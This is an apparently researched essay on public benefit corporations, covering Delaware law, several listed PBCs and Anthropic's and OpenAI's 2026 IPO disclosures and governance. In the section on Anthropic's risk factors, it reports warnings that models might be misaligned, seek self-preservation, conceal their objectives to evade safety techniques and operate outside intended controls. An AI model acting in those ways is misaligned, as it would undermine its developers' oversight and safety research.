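At a listed company with 100 million shares trading at $83, 2% would be 2 million shares, worth $166 million. The alternative threshold of $2 million would be about 24,100 shares, or 0.024% of the company. The dollar threshold is lower for any listed company worth more than $100 million. A foundation or a group of employees could meet it, but not SpaceX's 3% minimum.

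Few plaintiffs have sued despite the low threshold, partly because winning a mission case would usually cost the plaintiff money. The plaintiff would also have to show that the directors were uninformed or had a conflict of interest, or that no sensible person would approve their decision.

### The first ruling

A Delaware court first ruled on these duties on July 29, 2026, in Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park. The case involved MPower Financing, a private PBC that lends to international students. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) reports that MPower was running short of cash in early 2025 and risked breaching the terms of its debt. A committee of independent directors hired advisers, looked for other offers, and accepted financing from two existing lenders that would let them raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%.

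Other stockholders sued, arguing that the committee had the same duty as Twitter's directors in 2022, to get the best price once they were selling control. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that directors of a PBC have no such duty, because a rule that only price matters contradicts a statute that requires them to balance stockholders' financial interests with other interests. The law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that the PBC form is meant to keep directors who distrust a bidder from having to accept a very high offer.

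Cook dismissed the suit because the committee was informed and disinterested. He left open whether a court might examine the sale of a PBC more strictly in another case. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues read the ruling as giving PBC boards significant protection and flexibility.

That is a fair reading, but the case had little to do with the company's mission. The stockholders complained about the search for other offers and did not accuse the committee of neglecting students. The directors used the balancing statute as a defense in a dispute about money. They might not have needed it, since Cook wrote that he would almost certainly have dismissed the claim under the 2025 law that protects directors of all Delaware corporations.

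### Joining and leaving

Delaware at first let an ordinary corporation become a PBC only if holders of 90% of its stock approved, which Cooley (2020) thought made conversion nearly impossible for a public company. The legislature later lowered the threshold to two-thirds and required the same vote to stop being a PBC. Stockholders who objected to becoming part of a PBC could demand that the company buy them out at a price set by a court.

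In July 2020 Delaware abolished the two-thirds vote required to become a public benefit corporation or to stop being one. Either change now needs only an ordinary charter amendment, which normally takes a majority of the outstanding shares. The software company Veeva, already public, converted the following year. But the repeal also made it easier to drop a public benefit. In the prospectus it filed that June, Lemonade had told investors that a merger partner could discard its public benefit only with the approval of two-thirds of Lemonade's voting shares. The governor signed the repeal about two weeks after Lemonade's stock began trading.

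Vital Farms, which went public at the end of that month, wrote the protection into its own charter and told investors that amending or removing its public benefit would take at least two-thirds of the voting stock. Any PBC can add such a provision, which commits the company to more than a founder letter can.

### One warning in six prospectuses

Laureate wrote the first version of the standard risk factor, warning that it might act to benefit students and nearby communities "even if those actions do not maximize our short- or medium-term financial results" (quoted in Posner, 2015). The later companies used similar language.

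| Company and year of listing | Named benefit, in brief | What it warned might suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Laureate, 2017 | Access to education | "Short- or medium-term financial results" |
| Lemonade, 2020 | Insurance with charitable giving built in | "Financial results" |
| Vital Farms, 2020 | Ethically produced food, with care for farmers, workers and animals | "Stockholder value" |
| Coursera, 2021 | Access to learning | Financial performance or reputation |
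| Warby Parker, 2021 | Vision and eye health | Financial performance |
| Allbirds, 2021 | Environmental conservation | Financial performance |

Lemonade's sentence closely follows Laureate's but omits "short- or medium-term". Laureate asked investors to wait, as Bezos had, while Lemonade told them that some of the money might never come. Lemonade also warned that if stockholders' interests conflicted with its mission, there was "no guarantee such a conflict would be resolved in favor of" stockholders. This is more candid than anything in Google's or Facebook's founder letters, but it may owe more to a lawyer's editing than to a different philosophy, because NYSE quotes a Lemonade vice president calling profit and social impact "mutually reinforcing, rather than mutually exclusive".

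Much of the rest is boilerplate. Lemonade and Coursera both warned, in almost identical words, that a PBC makes a less attractive takeover target. Laureate and Lemonade both said the law required them to disclose their benefit reports publicly, but it requires only that they send the reports to stockholders. Vital Farms stated the requirement correctly. The other two companies' mistake did no harm, since a listed company can hardly keep a report private after sending it to all its stockholders, but it suggests that the drafters were working from earlier filings as well as from the statute.

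Vital Farms was also the most specific, describing decisions an investor could picture. It said it might build facilities with quality controls beyond what federal regulators require, change its policies at some cost to help farmers and workers, pay for community programs with no immediate return, or let those groups' interests influence its answer to a takeover bid. Some of the wording still looks borrowed, since "programs and services" fits a university better than an egg company.

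No company estimated what it might give up or named a profitable product it would stop selling. Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard* reproduces Coursera's summary of its main risks, which lists its public benefit corporation status last, after problems with intellectual property, outages and lawsuits.

### How Laureate lost its outside judge

Laureate's founder and chief executive, Doug Becker, had planned a more demanding letter to investors. In a draft, he wrote that the PBC idea could be "an empty promise" if companies did not measure themselves against an objective outside standard. Laureate had chosen B Lab's standard. B Lab is a nonprofit that certifies companies as "B Corporations" if they score at least 80 out of 200 on its assessment of their effects on workers, customers, communities and the environment.

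The SEC's staff objected that this made B Lab an expert, subject to expert liability under Section 11. Laureate's lawyer, Harmon (2016), replied that B Lab's certification had nothing to do with the company's legal status, and that the board would measure the public benefit against standards it set itself. He enclosed a revised letter without the sentence about an empty promise.

The same draft said that investing in a PBC's stock did not differ "materially" from investing in an ordinary company's, and that Laureate's pursuit of its public benefit would not materially affect stockholders' finances. Becker's original sentence gave readers a way to judge the company, but the revision left the board to assess itself. The staff's concern was reasonable, but this is another case in which securities law gave a company reason to promise less.

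### What five of the companies did

Laureate Education raised $490 million in 2017 by selling 35 million shares at $14 each. In 2020 and 2021 it sold most of its universities, including Walden University in the United States for about $1.5 billion, and paid much of the money to stockholders. Walden's students later alleged that the university had dragged out doctoral programs to collect more tuition, mostly while Laureate owned it. Walden and its new owner settled for $28.5 million in 2024 without admitting wrongdoing. The students sued as customers, and their case did not involve the balancing duty.

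Lemonade takes a fixed share of premiums and gives some of what remains after claims to charities that customers choose. It donated about $1.1 million in 2020, when it lost $122 million. Its finance chief said that investors hadn't objected to its status as a public benefit corporation, and ProgramBusiness' *Lemonade CFO Promotes Do-Good Status, Path to Profitability to New Investors* suggested that the relatively small size of the donations could be the reason. Lemonade also had a commercial reason to donate, because customers may be less inclined to cheat an insurer if they think the money would otherwise go to charity.

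Vital Farms' customers pay a premium for its eggs largely because the hens spend time outdoors, so treating hens well usually helps the company make money. It earned $53 million in 2024. In 2021, customers sued with help from the animal-rights group PETA, alleging that the company's advertising exaggerated how humanely it treated the birds.

Warby Parker helps distribute a pair of glasses to someone in need for every pair it sells. The program costs the company money, but Warby Parker has advertised it since its founding in 2010, and investors knew the cost before they bought shares.

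Coursera had warned investors that its PBC status might put off buyers, but it was still able to use its shares to buy a rival, Udemy. Announcing the merger in December 2025, Udemy (2025) said that Coursera's PBC status "remains unchanged", and Axios' *Coursera, Udemy complete merger to build AI-era skills giant* (2026) reported in May that the deal had closed. Under the old law, set out in the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019), Udemy would have needed the holders of two-thirds of its stock to approve a merger that turned its shares into shares of a PBC.

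No stockholder appears to have sued any of these companies to enforce the balance or to challenge directors for favoring the mission. Boards may have accepted lower profits in private decisions, and the benefit reports describe spending on good causes. But the companies picked public benefits close to what they already sold, so they rarely had to choose between the benefit and profit. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor, told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly.

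The companies also had supportive stockholders. Morrison Foerster's *Capital Markets Embrace a Novel Corporate Form* observed that control of the board or the stockholder vote meant Laureate, Lemonade and Vital Farms could all keep their missions after going public. Insiders and other large holders were to own 71.3% of Vital Farms after its offering.

### Allbirds becomes Smartbird

Allbirds went furthest in presenting itself as mission-driven. Its charter listed environmental conservation as its public benefit. eWeek's *Allbirds Exits Footwear, Pivots to AI Cloud Business as ‘NewBird AI’* quotes the company's aim to "reverse climate change through better business." The company first described its IPO as a "Sustainable Public Equity Offering" but dropped the phrase from later versions of the prospectus.

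A customer sued Allbirds over its claims about the carbon footprint of its shoes and the treatment of the sheep that supplied its wool. A federal judge in New York dismissed the case in 2022, treating the company's line that its sheep lived "the good life" as puffery.

Allbirds never made a profit. Its sales fell nearly 20% in 2025, to $152.5 million, and it lost $77 million, according to Retail Dive. In 2026 it agreed to sell its brand and other shoe assets for $39 million, about 1% of its peak market value in 2021. On April 15 it announced that it had raised $50 million to rent out computing power for AI, under the name NewBird AI. Fortune (2026) reported that it also asked stockholders to remove references to environmental conservation from its charter. Its AI chips would use a lot of power, and Intelligize's *Allbirds Does Some Sole Searching* quotes the company's explanation that the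 new business would be "less focused" on conservation.

The share price rose about sevenfold in one morning. The amendments took effect in June, and Asianet Newsable reported that the company had become Smartbird, Inc. and was no longer a public benefit corporation.

Allbirds is weak evidence that directors will sacrifice a mission for profit, because by 2026 it had no profitable shoe business to preserve. If the board had refused to change, the company might have gone bankrupt with no benefit to the climate. The case does show that the charter clause could do little once the money ran out. The clause required a stockholder vote, and the stockholders had an obvious reason to vote yes, but it did not oblige the company to stay in its original business or to find a buyer for the brand that would accept the same duty.

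The right to sue over balancing was also no obstacle. The company was worth around $20 million shortly before the announcement, so the 2% stake needed to sue would have cost about $400,000. But a suit could hardly have kept a benefit in the charter after the stockholders had lawfully removed it.

### Etsy without the legal form

Etsy, a marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, was an ordinary Delaware corporation that B Lab had certified in 2012. It was never a PBC, though it is often grouped with these companies. When it went public in April 2015, its chief executive, Chad Dickerson, presented it as a different kind of company, with a mission to "reimagine commerce in ways that build a more fulfilling and lasting world." Etsy also warned that losing its certification could harm its reputation.

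To be certified, companies had to write their obligations to groups other than shareholders into their legal structure, as B Lab had required Laureate to do. Etsy had until the end of 2017 to become a PBC, which at the time would have taken the votes of two-thirds of its stock. It had no shares with extra votes and no founder who controlled the outcome.

By early 2017 Etsy's growth had slowed and its costs were high. Black-and-White Capital, an investment firm with about 2% of the stock, publicly criticized its spending and called for changes, including a possible sale. The private-equity firm TPG and an ally built a larger stake. On May 2 the board replaced Chad Dickerson, the chief executive, with Josh Silverman, a board member, and announced 80 job cuts. Another 140 followed in June, bringing the total to more than a fifth of the staff. In November Silverman said that Etsy would not convert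 to a public benefit corporation and would let its B Corp certification lapse.

Etsy's shares, which traded at around $11 when Dickerson left, were worth more than $200 by early 2021. Sellers paid for some of this rise, since Etsy increased its commission from 3.5% to 5% in 2018. When it raised the commission again in 2022, to 6.5%, thousands of sellers went on strike. Etsy still pursued some social goals, and in 2019 it began paying to offset the carbon emissions from shipping its sellers' packages.

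PBC status might not have saved the old Etsy. It would have given the directors a lawful reason to refuse a sale and to keep spending on the mission, but the investors could still have nominated their own candidates for the board, and the new directors could have balanced the same three interests differently. The statute doesn't require a PBC to keep its staff, its fees or its chief executive. Etsy needed stockholders who would vote for the mission, and PBC status doesn't guarantee that a company will have them.

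### Protection for directors, or less accountability?

Legal scholars disagree about whether the public benefit corporation is an improvement. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, argued in 2014 that the form makes it easier for directors to "do the right thing". In a passage that Greco and Guarnera quote, he wrote that the business judgment rule would protect a board's good-faith balancing. Directors who want to treat workers or customers well no longer have to pretend that every such decision is meant to enrich stockholders. Strine recognized that stockholders would still elect the board, so the form would work only if enough of them cared about the mission.

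Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon were more skeptical in a 2021 study of listed and other large PBCs. They found most of the purposes in the charters too vague and aspirational to have legal force or reliably check the company. In 2020, Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita argued more broadly against asking directors to serve everyone. They said directors who answer to several groups with conflicting interests can defend almost any decision by pointing to one of them, even a decision that mainly suits themselves. This makes directors less accountable to stockholders without making them more accountable to anyone else.

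The critics are right that the intended recipients of a public benefit cannot enforce it, so it depends on the goodwill of whoever controls the votes. MPower's directors also showed that a board can use the balancing statute to defeat a complaint that has nothing to do with the public benefit.

Public benefit corporations are probably more accountable than critics fear, because stockholders keep the vote. They used it to remove Allbirds' public benefit, and the investors who changed Etsy never had to go to court. The form helps willing directors, but only modestly. The business judgment rule already covers most good deeds, so the form matters mainly when directors are selling the company or making a sacrifice so large and permanent that they could not honestly call it good for stockholders.

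None of the six companies' boards has publicly made a sacrifice of that size. If one did, the statute would protect it from a lawsuit but not from being voted out at the next election. To keep its seats, the board would need supportive stockholders or a voting body whose members do not profit from the shares. Anthropic and OpenAI, both PBCs, have each given such a body some power over the choice of directors.

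## What Anthropic told investors in 2026

Anthropic is far larger than any public benefit corporation that listed before it, and its mission is more likely to cost it money. Vital Farms can treat its hens well and charge more for the eggs, but an AI developer that decides its next model is dangerous may have to stop building the product its investors funded. Anthropic told investors in 2026 that it might delay or withhold models and that it had already put off one training run, but that wording does not require it to pause.

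### The offering

In June, days after Anthropic sent its draft to the SEC, its president, Daniela Amodei, told a Bloomberg conference that training AI models is extremely capital-intensive and that public markets suit such a business, according to 杨 in *Anthropic：高昂的计算成本是推动IPO的主因，呼吁全球暂缓前沿AI研发*.

Anthropic made its S-1 public on October 26 and added its third-quarter figures on November 2. Revenue for the quarter was $17.0 billion, which Anthropic said was more than 12 times that of a year earlier. Some critics had suspected that Anthropic left the quarter out of the first version because growth had slowed. Mowshowitz thought the 26 days between the end of the quarter and the filing were too few to prepare results to the standard of an S-1, and the quick amendment supports that view.

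The SEC declared the registration statement effective on November 18, and Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 a share the same day. A sentence from the October version matters under Section 11 only if it was still in the statement on that date.

Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic had marketed the shares at $70 to $78. Anthropic and some existing stockholders sold 980 million shares for a record $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion went to the company before fees. The sale price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, closed that day at $97.17, and had fallen to $87.64 by November 23.

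### The founders' letter

Anthropic published its founders' letter as a separate PDF on its offering website, where it comes first in the menu, ahead of the roadshow video. That makes the PDF a free writing prospectus, a written offer outside the formal prospectus that isn't part of the registration statement. An investor misled by the PDF would therefore sue under Section 12(a)(2) or Rule 10b-5. Section 11 would cover the same words only where they also appear in the registration statement, as Page and Brin's did in 2004.

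The difference is smaller than it sounds. Someone who bought in the offering could still recover for a careless misstatement, but would not have the easy claim against every director and everyone who signed.

The passage that Anthropic displays above the link to the letter contains little to sue over. The founders write that they believe AI is "one of the most consequential technologies in human history", and say it could speed up science and economic growth and help cure major diseases "if managed well". The first statement is an opinion that they surely hold. The condition in the second is the passage's only hint of danger, and it does not specify who would manage AI or what that might cost. Page and Brin told investors in one sentence that they would forgo some short-term gains, but Anthropic's founders make no such offer in this passage, which most visitors to the site will see first.

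### The warnings about AI itself

*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) counted about 94 pages of risk factors in the roughly 300-page filing. In those pages, Anthropic acknowledged that worry about existential risk exists even "within our organization". It warned that highly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" because they were misaligned (pursuing goals their developers did not intend) or trying to preserve themselves.

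Some of the less dramatic warnings are more useful to an investor. Anthropic disclosed that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could therefore undermine the work meant to catch misalignment. The company also reported that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Anthropic was describing a problem that already existed, which Alphabet and Facebook had failed to do.

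Anthropic was less direct when it warned that misaligned behavior "could" result in models operating outside its intended controls. It had publicly reported incidents of roughly that kind before filing. A buyer would probably struggle to show that the company had hidden them, but the warning would be safer if it mentioned them.

The company also warned that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Investors would bear any uninsured losses, up to the full value of their shares.

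Nolan thought the risk disclosures were perhaps the wildest from any company going public. Mowshowitz read the filing less generously. He found the mentions of existential risk brief and in the passive voice, and concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He thought the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. The two readings are compatible, because ninety-four pages can contain both an extraordinary sentence and a lot of routine text, and lawyers have every reason to surround such a sentence with boilerplate.

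### Safety as a cost and as a product

Anthropic told investors that its safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). PBCs typically warn that their public benefit might hurt their results, as Coursera and Warby Parker did without explaining how. Anthropic's warning is more specific, since slower progress could let a rival release a better model first.

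Anthropic also expects safety to make money. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps research on safety and interpretability (the study of how models work internally) inside the business because it has "for-profit value" as well as a public benefit. This is plausible, since a bank that lets an AI agent move money will pay more for one that follows instructions. But a model that nobody can buy earns nothing, however safe it is, so the commercial case for safety is a stronger reason to make careful products than to pause.

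The filing does describe one refusal that cost the company money. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, because those would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however it ended.

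Google also gave up Pentagon work on principle, over Project Maven, but it did so after its employees protested, and it lost little. Anthropic's managers chose to refuse and kept refusing after the government retaliated. Anthropic had no public stockholders at the time, so the refusal is good evidence about the founders but doesn't show how the prospectus will affect their decisions.

### What the filing says about a pause

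The passage in Anthropic's filing that comes closest to discussing a pause is about model releases. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that before each release, the company's Frontier Red Team, which probes models for dangerous abilities, analyzes how the new model could help cyberattackers. Anthropic then decides case by case, and its assessments may lead it to delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use. A committee of the board helps oversee safety and security.

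The second relevant passage, as reported by EconoTimes, describes how Anthropic delayed pre-training a new base model by more than a month to strengthen its defenses against theft of the model's weights. Pre-training is the first and usually the longest stage of building a model, and the weights are the numbers that store what the model has learned. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

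Neither passage creates a duty. The word "may" reserves a right that directors already have, since those of any company can delay a product and those of a PBC have extra protection when they do it for the public's sake. It is also hard to read the wording as a statement of intent, because Anthropic did not name a test result that would lead it to hold a model back. The past delay in pre-training makes the warning more believable, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to delaying again.

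The firmest statement is about the Frontier Red Team. If Anthropic had been releasing models without that team's analysis when the registration statement took effect, buyers could sue over the claim, as they could over Larkfield's sentence about its outside laboratory. But the claim is only that the analysis takes place, so it would still be true if Anthropic released a model that failed.

Anthropic also gave investors reason to expect it to move fast. Mowshowitz reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. The company warned that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this. Because the filing contains warnings about both risks, investors could hardly claim surprise if Anthropic slowed down and fell behind, or if it pressed on and caused an accident.

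### Who could order a pause

The cover of Anthropic's S-1 describes a "novel capital and corporate governance structure". The public bought Class A shares, which have one vote each. Anthropic's business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which have no votes on ordinary matters. Neither group can outvote the seven co-founders, who jointly own the company that holds the only Class F share. That share has no claim on profits, but it always carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally.

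The Class F share always has 50.1% of the votes. That makes it stronger than the ten-vote shares at Google and Facebook, because new stock can't dilute it. The founders can also sell any amount of their own stock without losing control.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is the counterweight. Its five trustees have no financial stake in the company, and it votes through a special share, Class T. According to the cover, the trust "generally" elects and removes a majority of the board, but Ortutay explains that it fills only three of the seven seats by itself. The other stockholders, in practice the founders, fill another three. The trust nominates the seventh director but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Ortutay expects the founders to control.

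| Who | What they could do about a pause | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Start one, or decide to go ahead | The board can overrule or replace the chief executive |
| The board | Order or end one by majority vote | Neither the trust nor the founders can fill four seats alone |
| The LTBT | Replace three directors, and refuse approval in one type of case | It cannot give managers orders |
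| The founders, through Class F | Elect three directors and influence the choice of a fourth | They cannot elect the trust's three |
| Employees, through Class E | Vote on certain limited matters | They have no vote in ordinary elections through that class |
| Public stockholders | Sell, or in some cases sue | The founders outvote them |

If Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wanted to stop training a model and a hedge fund wanted him to continue, the fund would lose. Even if it bought every Class A share on the market, it would have less than half the votes, and if it sued, the directors could point to their duty to balance profit against the public benefit. Anthropic's founders have at least as much freedom to give up money as Page and Brin had when Google left China.

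Now suppose Amodei wants to continue and the trustees think he should stop. They can't order him to stop, but they can ask their three directors to push for a pause and replace any who refuse. Those directors would still need a fourth vote. The seventh director might provide it, though the founders' committee will have approved that person. The law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that the trustees may be unable to remove a majority of the board. The structure is therefore far better at protecting a pause the founders want than at forcing one they oppose.

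Mowshowitz thinks the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders hold Class E stock, which has no economic rights. These employees might side with the trustees in a dispute over safety, but many also own ordinary stock and could lose a good part of their savings in a long pause. They may have more influence by threatening to leave than by voting, as Google's staff showed over Maven.

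Mowshowitz expects the trust to take over once enough founders have left. He still sees it as a body for good governance in general rather than AI safety specifically.

Outsiders can do little to make the trust work as described and keep directors honest. Sharma found that a stockholder or group can sue to enforce the trust agreement only after holding at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year, and must keep that stake until the case ends. The trustees, the company and the founders' entity can enforce it without meeting the threshold. Anthropic had about 17 billion shares in June, counting those it might still issue, so 10% of that total would have cost about $140 billion at the offering price. The required stake would have cost less, because some of those shares have no votes and some did not yet exist, but certainly tens of billions. A stockholder needs only $2 million of stock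 to sue over the balancing duty, which directors can easily satisfy.

### The scaling policy

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of internal rules for deciding when it can safely train and release more capable models. The original version committed the company to pausing training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. In February 2026 Anthropic revised the policy, dropping that unilateral commitment but keeping a narrower one, broadly to delay development if its leaders judged both that Anthropic was ahead of the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

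Under the current policy, as Sharma describes it, Anthropic writes a Risk Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether its assessment of the risks is adequate and whether the resulting plans can go ahead. However, if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds relatively little to risks that other developers will create anyway, the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the report.

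This exception is the closest thing the trustees have to a veto. It also applies to the right argument, because a company under commercial pressure is most likely to be convinced that "someone else will build it." Its weakness is that managers write the report, so they influence how heavily it appears to rely on that argument. Sharma asks who would ensure that the company gets the approvals before it proceeds, and how it would settle a disagreement among managers, directors and trustees.

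The revision made the prospectus easier to write. Under the 2023 rule, saying that Anthropic "may" delay a model would have understated its promise, and the lawyers would have had to warn investors that a safety test could halt the business. After February, "may" was mostly accurate. The company sent its draft to the SEC about four months later, and the timing is suggestive but doesn't establish a connection. Anthropic also had its own reason for the change, which it has since defended in public.

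The policy remains a company document, so Anthropic could revise it again without a stockholder vote, as Google did when it removed the weapons pledge from its AI principles.

### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic first argues that a slower pace would probably be good. In a June blog post that 杨 reported, Marina Favaro, who leads Anthropic's policy work, and co-founder Jack Clark wrote that the world should be able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that society and alignment research can catch up. They proposed an international agreement with verification, but admitted that verification would be harder than for nuclear weapons because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo.

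They then warned that whoever continues while others pause may take the lead. If Anthropic paused alone and less careful developers continued, those developers would end up with the most capable models. The pause might also gain very little time, because the others would reach the same dangerous abilities a few months later. On this view, a company that wants AI development to slow down should stay at the front, use its position to argue for rules that bind everyone, and slow down when the others do.

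The argument is strongest against a long pause and much weaker against a pause of a few weeks, which would rarely change which developers are ahead. A developer with a clear lead can also use some of that lead to work on safety without losing first place, and the narrower commitment in the February policy seems to reflect this.

A harder problem is that every developer can make the same argument. If several companies each believe they are the careful one, none will stop, and each will have a respectable reason to continue. The argument also justifies almost exactly what a profit-seeking company would do anyway. It may still be right, but outsiders can learn little about Anthropic's motives from hearing it.

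In September, Dario Amodei gave skeptics some grounds for doubt. He called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed his proposal to put outside auditors inside the leading laboratories. Days later, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model before its offering to counter OpenAI's momentum. The reported plan is consistent with Amodei's call if he meant that the laboratories should slow down together, but it also shows how little the call alone restrained Anthropic.

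Mowshowitz inferred the same position from the filing. Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with an employee's access, but would consider the rest of the program worthwhile only if the whole industry joined.

### Five percent for the public, and a revocable 80%

Anthropic's most measurable commitment to the public was a transfer of stock. Canelakes reported that the company moved 846.8 million shares, 5% of its stock, to a new Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offering price. Google, by comparison, had set aside about 1% of its stock for philanthropy. Anthropic's board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. But the fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, so the shares have not gone to anyone independent, and the fund has no timetable for giving the money away.

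The seven co-founders separately pledged to give away 80% of their personal stakes. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the latest private share price. Less than a month later, the pledge was worth $112 billion at the offering price. In the filing, Anthropic called the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that are not legally binding.

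Few companies label an aspiration this clearly. Nobody who read the phrase could later claim that it bound the founders, and the rest of the mission language would be easier to interpret if it had similar labels.

The donations also create an awkward incentive, because the fund and the founders' pledges are both in stock. If a pause cut the share price by 10% from the offering price, the fund would lose about $7 billion and the pledges about $11 billion. A founder who believes the money will do a lot of good could sincerely conclude that protecting the share price is part of the mission. The founders also can't sell for up to a year, so they have a personal reason to care about the price in late 2027.

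### The comptroller and other critics

Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, helps oversee pension funds with about $330 billion in assets. In October he asked Amodei in a letter to pause the offering until Anthropic had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, as Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* reported. Arguing partly as an investor, Levine warned that a catastrophic accident after the listing could badly damage the share price, according to 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026).

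Levine's argument has an advantage over the one that failed in McRitchie's suit against Meta's directors. He pointed to a harm to Anthropic's own stockholders, which any board must take seriously, rather than asking the company to protect the rest of the city's portfolio. But he had little leverage, since the city's existing stake was worth less than $10 million, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*.

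Anthropic opened talks with the office of Levine, the New York comptroller, according to La República's *Anthropic inicia conversaciones con el Contralor de Nueva York* (2026). It had just given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, employee-level access to assess the company's risks. Anthropic did not postpone the offering. On November 2, after the filing had become public, Levine repeated his warning and also objected to the offering's weakened shareholder rights, according to البيان's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026).

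Levine's two complaints are in tension. Stronger shareholder rights would make it easier for a pension fund to demand more caution, but other investors could use the same rights to demand less, and the investors who organized at Etsy wanted higher profits. He could answer that he wants a structure that lets someone other than the founders insist on caution. The LTBT is supposed to provide that, but it is one vote short of being able to.

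Ortutay's experts worried more about measurement. Sarah Kreps of Cornell thought that people immersed in Silicon Valley might not ask the right questions about what benefits the public. She also wondered whether Anthropic would loosen its models' restrictions as Chinese competitors offered models that answer anything. Gradual loosening seems more likely to erode the mission than a refusal to pause, because each small change would look reasonable and none would require a board vote.

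The harshest criticism came on the day of pricing, when *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it weakened its pledges and raced to build self-improving AI. The signatories included the legal scholars Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig and the economist Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel prize for work on contracts that can't cover every situation. The charge about weakened pledges is fair when applied to the pause commitment, but the one about investors is harder to sustain because Anthropic told them in the prospectus that safety might cost them money. A court would probably treat the safety branding as puffery.

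### A delay after the listing

On November 30, eleven days after trading began, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reported that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people from its model-building teams to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

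This may overlap with the delay described in the prospectus, which also concerned the theft of weights and had already lasted more than a month. If it does, attentive investors knew part of the news before they bought. If Anthropic had settled on a much longer delay by November 18 and left it out of the prospectus, buyers could in principle complain of an omission. But they would have had no losses to claim, because the shares rose about 7% when the market opened that morning.

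The rise is some evidence, though weak, that stockholders won't punish caution. Anthropic went on selling its existing models, so the delay cost it no immediate revenue. In the same essay, Amodei also proposed laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals, which investors may have liked. A pause that let a competitor take customers would be a much better test.

The laws he proposed would require risk assessments of internal training runs, independent testing and audits, and evaluators inside the laboratories. He also wanted a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. He still considered a complete halt to AI development unrealistic and undesirable.

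Anthropic will try the waiting period on its own, which goes somewhat further than Mowshowitz had expected from the filing. Its wait is 14 days, less than a quarter of the shorter wait Amodei wants the law to require of everyone.

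## OpenAI's unpublished prospectus and its existing commitments

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival and the maker of ChatGPT, has also sent the SEC a draft prospectus, but the public has not seen it. Much of what the prospectus would have to describe is already known, because OpenAI made promises about safety for years before it planned to sell shares. It made some of them to two state governments, which can take it to court.

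### From filing to delay

OpenAI announced on June 8, 2026, a week after Anthropic, that it had submitted a confidential S-1. "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," the company wrote, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. It had not chosen a date for the offering and thought some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company. Its valuation was then $852 billion.

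By the end of June OpenAI was leaning toward 2027 for its IPO. The New York Times reported that a top consideration was SpaceX's offering, after which SpaceX's shares jumped and then quickly tumbled. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that chief executive Sam Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. In August, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Frier Tells Employees Not To Worry About Anthropic's IPO*, finance chief Sarah Friar told staff that the company was aiming for 2027 but could list earlier if growth stayed strong.

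On September 11, Altman gave Fortune a different reason: "Given everything happening with safety," it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public." Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reports that he ruled out 2026 when pressed, citing the work remaining on safety and on cooperation between the industry and governments.

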